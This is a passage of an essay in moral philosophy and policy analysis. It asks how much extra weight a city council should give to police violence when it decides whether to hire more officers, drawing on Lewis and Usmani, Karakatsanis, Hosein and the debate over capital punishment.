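Lewis and Usmani expect their proposal to prevent about 4,000 homicides a year and lead to 7.8 million more arrests. Karakatsanis (2022), a civil rights lawyer, quotes these figures in an attack on their article. In a draft they circulated in February 2022, Lewis and Usmani also expect police to kill about 900 fewer people a year, half the number they estimate police kill now.

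The draft puts these effects on one rough scale. If a year in prison is half as good as a year outside, keeping two million people out of prison is like saving a million years of life every year, or about 15,000 whole lives. If an arrest is as bad as three days in prison, 8 million arrests are as bad as losing about 500 lives.

If the forecast is right, giving official violence extra weight makes the case for hiring stronger. A fall of 900 in police killings is worth 900 lives at w = 1 and 3,600 at w = 4. But suppose police killings instead rose in proportion to the number of officers. Lewis and Usmani start from about 697,000 officers, so half a million more would be a 72 per cent increase, and the police would kill about 1,300 more people a year. The table shows the net number of lives saved by the additional officers, leaving out the benefit to prisoners.

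| Police killings | w = 1 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 900 | 4,400 | 7,100 |
| Stay the same | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Rise by 1,300 | 2,200 | −1,700 |

In the last row, hiring the officers stops being worthwhile once w exceeds about 2.7. The true limit would be higher, because many police killings are lawful and the extra weight wouldn't apply to them.

Adding the 15,000 lives from shorter sentences would raise the limit to about 14. Whether to add them depends on what else the government could do. It could release prisoners without hiring more police, in which case the benefit to prisoners would be no argument for more police. Lewis and Usmani treat shorter sentences and more police as a package because they are asking how to divide a fixed budget for prisons and police. They would like to spend much more on the social causes of crime, but doubt that American voters will agree soon.

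### Would the police kill fewer people?

The forecast of fewer police killings rests partly on evidence that police tend to kill fewer people in countries with more officers per homicide. Lewis and Usmani report the same pattern across American counties. They accept that this doesn't prove their case, since something else, such as inequality, could make both criminals and police more violent.

They also suggest two ways in which a small police force and long sentences could lead to more killings. Officers who catch only a few violent offenders may try to deter the rest by treating those few brutally. And suspects who face decades in prison have more reason to fight. In 2007 a man robbing a doughnut shop in Pennsylvania shot a police officer in the forehead as the officer came in. He could have gotten up to 30 years in prison for the robbery alone.

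Recent American figures don't fit the forecast well. According to Mother Jones (2025), the police killed at least 1,226 people in 2024, 18 per cent more than in 2019, and the number had risen every year since 2020. The Niskanen Center reports that police killings fell slightly in 2025 but were still higher than in any year on record before 2023. Murders had been falling, and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* describes a modest recent rise in officers per resident. The number of officers per homicide was therefore rising, and on Lewis and Usmani's theory police killings should have fallen.

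This doesn't refute them, because they propose a much larger change that includes shorter prison sentences. Police killings also fell slightly in many Democratic-leaning states that passed reforms after George Floyd's murder, so the rules officers work under may matter as well as the number of officers. But a council should not count on police killings halving when it decides how many officers to hire. It should also check what happens if police killings rise, in which case it needs a value for w.

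Lewis and Usmani's forecast of 4,000 fewer homicides is more cautious because it allows for a large drop in the effect of each additional officer as police forces grow. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* estimates that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides a year. At that rate, half a million more officers would prevent 50,000 a year, far more than the number committed in the United States, so the effect must shrink.

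### Force that doesn't kill

Karakatsanis objects that Lewis and Usmani treat arrests as almost the only drawback of having more police. They define police violence as killing, which leaves out beatings, taserings, home raids and sexual assaults by officers. Karakatsanis also expects a larger police force to have more political power and use it to lobby for longer sentences, which would undo the other half of the proposal.

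The objection about non-lethal force could matter even if police killings fall as forecast. Lewis and Usmani cite estimates that put the social cost of a murder at about $7 million and that of an assault at just under $40,000, so roughly 175 assaults are as bad as one murder. Suppose officers used force in 5 per cent of the additional arrests (a made-up figure) and each use was as bad as an assault. That would be 390,000 uses of force, equivalent to about 2,200 killings. Subtracting the forecast fall of 900 police killings leaves an increase in official violence equivalent to about 1,300 killings, and the limit on w is again about 2.7.

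If officers used force in only 2 per cent of the arrests, the harm would be equivalent to about 900 killings. That would cancel the fall in police killings, so w would not affect the result. Both calculations probably overstate the harm, because much of the force that officers use in arrests is lawful and slight. The number of arrests is also uncertain: UCLA Luskin's *Weisburst on Impact of Expanding Police Forces* (2021) gives a range of 7 to 22 additional low-level arrests per officer, which would mean 3.5 million to 11 million in total.

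Karakatsanis also disputes the claim that the United States has relatively few police. A census figure of about 1.23 million officers is 76 per cent higher than the one Lewis and Usmani used, and would put the country slightly above the median rich country in officers per resident. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Academic Policing of Academics on Policing*, Lewis and Usmani replied that the United States would still have fewer officers per homicide. This seems right, since the higher count only raises the number of US officers per homicide from about a ninth of the median developed country's to about a fifth.

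They replied that crime does some of the same social harm to disadvantaged people as policing does. That is a fair point about fear and trauma, but it doesn't help estimate how many people half a million more officers would injure. Aaron Chalfin, a criminal justice researcher whose work they cite, told The Harvard Crimson that the benefits of policing are easier to measure than its harms because there are good national data on crime. He therefore expects people to keep disagreeing about how large the harms are.

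If a council thinks its records miss half of all assaults by officers, it should double its estimate of their number and leave w unchanged, because w should reflect only how bad each assault is. Raising w could produce the same total, but the higher weight would be wrong as soon as the records improved.

### More punishment but no extra weight

Lewis has since addressed the value of w more directly in *The Weight of Police Violence* (2025). Lewis argues that police officers are morally liable to greater punishment than civilians for similar violent offences, but that policymakers deciding on the size of a police force should give police violence no more intrinsic weight than ordinary violence between people. On this view, w should be 1 for that decision, apart from any side effects on fear and trust.

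Lewis's abstract describes the two principles as mutually reinforcing, but they seem to conflict. If an officer's assault is serious enough to deserve a longer sentence, one would expect a council to try harder to prevent it. The following argument that the principles reinforce each other is a reconstruction, not Lewis's own.

Suppose a father has pushed his daughter into a lake and a stranger has pushed in another girl. Both girls are drowning, and a lifeguard can reach only one of them. The father has done something worse than the stranger and perhaps deserves a longer sentence. But this gives the lifeguard no reason to choose the father's daughter, because both girls will lose the same thing if nobody rescues them. The father's special duty applies to his own conduct and doesn't affect which child other people should rescue.

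On this view, the council is like the lifeguard. An officer's duty to protect the passer-by explains why he deserves more punishment for breaking her arm. But the council has to protect both her and the people whom strangers would attack. If it rejected patrols because it counted one assault by an officer as four by strangers, a stranger's victim could reasonably ask why her broken arm counted for a quarter as much as somebody else's.

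The principles may also support each other because they have the same source. Gardner thinks an officer's violence is especially grave because the police exist to protect people from violence. If so, it would be odd for the council to leave more people unprotected because officers sometimes betray that duty. Punishing violent officers more severely is a way to take the betrayal seriously without giving up any protection. If the punishment deters officers, it also makes a larger force safer.

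Someone might object that the lifeguard arrives after both wrongs have happened, so she can only prevent the harm. Suppose she could stop either the father or the stranger before he pushed a girl in. Some people would then feel a reason to stop the father, because that prevents the worse wrong. I think this reason is weak, since the other girl drowns if the lifeguard acts on it. It might break a tie, but it would be hard to justify letting strangers drown two girls to stop one father from drowning his daughter.

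A more difficult objection is that the council, unlike the lifeguard, isn't a bystander, because the officer works for the city.

### What the state does and what it allows

If an officer on a council's patrol breaks someone's arm, the state has arguably broken it. If the council instead keeps its officers at home and strangers break three arms, the state has only allowed the harm. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to allow a similar harm. If this applies to governments, a council has a reason to set w above 1 that is separate from the officer's special duty.

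In their draft, Lewis and Usmani reply to an extreme version of this view, on which no amount of private violence could justify coercion by the state. They argue that a state without coercion couldn't collect taxes, and so couldn't pay for public services or a welfare system. This is a good answer to the extreme view, but it leaves open the more moderate view that harm by the state counts several times as much as harm the state fails to prevent.

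The philosopher Adam Hosein defends applying the distinction between doing and allowing harm to governments in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*. He begins with a driver on the way to rescue five people from drowning. A man with a broken leg is lying in the road, and the driver can reach the five in time only by running over and killing him. Most people think the driver must not do it. Hosein thinks the same is true of a police officer on duty, because officers are people too, and acting for the government doesn't change the difference between killing someone and failing to save someone.

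If the same reasoning were used to set the size of a police force, w would have to be above 5. The council would then have to reject the night patrols, because they prevent only three assaults by strangers for each one an officer commits. Chicago would also have to give up its additional tactical officer, who was worth employing only at weights up to about 1.82.

Hosein argues that the state has extra reasons both to help its citizens and not to harm them, so its special duty to protect them leaves the balance between the two unchanged. Suppose a private person's duty not to break an arm has a strength of 50 and the duty to prevent a broken arm has a strength of 10. If public office doubles both, they become 100 and 20, and the ratio is still 5 to 1.

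Public office therefore has no special importance in this argument. A private charity that sent out its own patrols would have to use the same ratio, since it too would be doing harm through its guards. Someone who thinks official violence is worse than a private guard's would also need one of the earlier arguments about authority.

### Sunstein and Vermeule's objection

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that if each execution deters enough murders, a serious commitment to the sanctity of life may require the death penalty. Some people object that the state would be killing the people it executes, whereas it merely fails to save murder victims. Sunstein and Vermeule deny that governments can rely on this distinction between acts and omissions, which they consider misleading here because government is a special kind of moral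 agent.

Hosein explains their reasoning with two packages of policies. The first includes a ban on murder and long prison sentences for murderers. The second adds the death penalty and leads to fewer deaths overall. A government that picks the first package is still acting in many ways, and it knows that more people will die. So, on this argument, it harms the people whom the death penalty would have saved. A council that turns down the night patrols would likewise be choosing a package of laws, street lights and existing officers under which strangers break three more arms.

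Hosein answers that the objection to executions is that they involve doing something terrible to a person, not that they involve more activity by the state, and that only the second package includes doing such a thing. Avoiding harm can require action. A driver who has accidentally swerved on to the pavement has to turn the wheel to avoid killing a pedestrian, and if he doesn't, he kills the pedestrian rather than merely letting him die. Similarly, a state may need courts, inspectors and a good deal of money to avoid imprisoning innocent people, but imprisoning them is still something it does.

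The law professor Carol Steiker gave a different reply in the same series of articles, *The ethics and empirics of capital punishment*. Steiker accepts that governments have special moral duties, but denies that these duties make failing to deter a murder morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. The state kills on purpose when it executes someone, but it doesn't intend the murders it fails to prevent. Steiker also thinks executions involve a distinctive kind of injustice. The economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers attacked the deterrence studies the argument depended on, but Steiker's reply would stand even if the studies were sound.

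*Killing in Good Conscience*, another response to Sunstein and Vermeule, argues that their logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions. Suppose the police could deter 200 muggings by beating one innocent man in public and pretending that he was a mugger. If a government can't distinguish between harming people and failing to protect them, it has to approve of the beating, at least as long as the public doesn't find out. Few people would accept that, so the distinction probably matters for governments.

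### Hiring people who may do harm

Even if the distinction matters, it probably doesn't give the council a reason to reject the patrols. Steiker's point about purpose doesn't provide one, because the council foresees both the officer's assault and the strangers' assaults but intends neither.

The council is also less directly involved than the driver who runs over the man in the road. After the council votes, an officer decides to ignore his orders and training and breaks someone's arm. Hosein argues that when the state fails to stop a private killing, its complicity is usually limited because other people's choices intervene. If that is right, the officer's choice to disobey should also limit the council's responsibility for hiring him.

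The city still bears some responsibility for the officer's violence, because it chose him for the job and gave him a weapon and the power to stop people. Hosein treats what officers do on duty as action by the state. One can accept this and still think that the councillors didn't break anyone's arm, just as a company can owe damages for an employee's assault that its directors would never have approved.

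A city that expands its bus service knows that its drivers will occasionally kill a pedestrian. If the new buses take enough cars off the road to prevent three deaths for each one they cause, hardly anyone would tell the city to reject them on the grounds that it would be killing one person to save three. Yet a bus driver must not run over one pedestrian to save three others.

The difference seems to be that the city isn't sacrificing anyone in particular. Each resident is less likely to die on the road if the buses run. In the driver's case, the man on the road dies and gains nothing from the rescue. The night patrols are more like the buses, provided that they reduce each resident's total risk of a broken arm.

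An officer who breaks someone's arm on purpose is far more to blame than a bus driver who kills someone by accident, but that doesn't make the city more responsible for what the officer did. If anything, the city is more responsible for the accident, because the driver was doing what it had asked.

Lowering everyone's risk doesn't always justify harm by the state. Many people would reject Pogge's imaginary reform of murder trials even though it would make every citizen safer. But the state would authorize the executions under that reform, whereas it forbids the officer's assault.

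### People who bear more of the risk

Even if patrols make the city as a whole safer, a young man whom the police stop every week may face more violence with them than without them. He can then complain that the council is protecting his neighbours at his expense, which makes his position closer to that of the man in the road.

Lewis and Usmani address a related worry about fairness, arguing that giving priority to people who are worse off favours hiring more police. Black people and the poor are over-represented among people arrested for petty offences, but even more so among murder victims and prisoners. Hiring more police would therefore, on balance, shift burdens to people who are somewhat better off.

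The economists' study of police force size supports part of this. Relative to population, adding officers reduces homicides of Black people by twice as much as homicides of white people. But the additional arrests for minor offences also fall disproportionately on Black people. More police on a street may make a Black grandmother much safer and her grandson less safe, and an average for the whole group can't show whether each person gains.

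This doesn't require a higher w. If the grandson faces more danger in total, the council can count that as unfair whether the danger comes from officers or from a gang. A multiplier on all official violence would be a clumsy way to help him, since it would give the same extra weight to an officer's assault on a wealthy resident who gains from the patrols. The council would do better to estimate how each group's risks change and give more weight to the groups that end up worse off.

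### Violence that the authorities tolerate

The argument for setting w at 1 assumes that the city actually forbids its officers to attack innocent people. Suppose that officers at one station routinely beat suspects, that their commanders know, and that nobody has lost a job over it. The beatings are then more than a risk of employing people. The council can't say that a disobedient officer's choice came between its decision and the injury, because in practice the officer wasn't disobeying anyone. This is close to what Pogge calls official disrespect, and if the council sends that station more officers, it shares responsibility for what they do.

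A council could therefore give extra weight to assaults by officers only where the authorities tolerate them. For a well-disciplined force, it would use w = 1. For a station like the one above, it might consider weights from 1 to 4 and refuse additional officers unless the benefit outweighed the harm at every weight in that range. Suppose that ten more officers at that station would prevent nine assaults by strangers and commit three themselves. The council should not add them, because the plan passes at w = 1 but fails at any weight above 3. If the station punished its violent officers, the council would use w = 1 and the same plan would pass.

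Lewis's second principle would rule this out if he means it to apply to every police force. But on the reconstruction above, a council can accept that principle partly because courts account for the extra gravity of official violence by punishing it more heavily. American courts seldom convict violent officers, so an American council can't rely on them to do this.

Giving extra weight only to tolerated violence has practical drawbacks. The council would have to judge how well a force disciplines its officers, and a chief who wanted more staff could make the figures look better by discouraging complaints. The council would therefore need evidence that the chief doesn't control, such as hospital records or surveys of residents. But it would need the same evidence to estimate how many people the force's officers injure, whatever weight it used.
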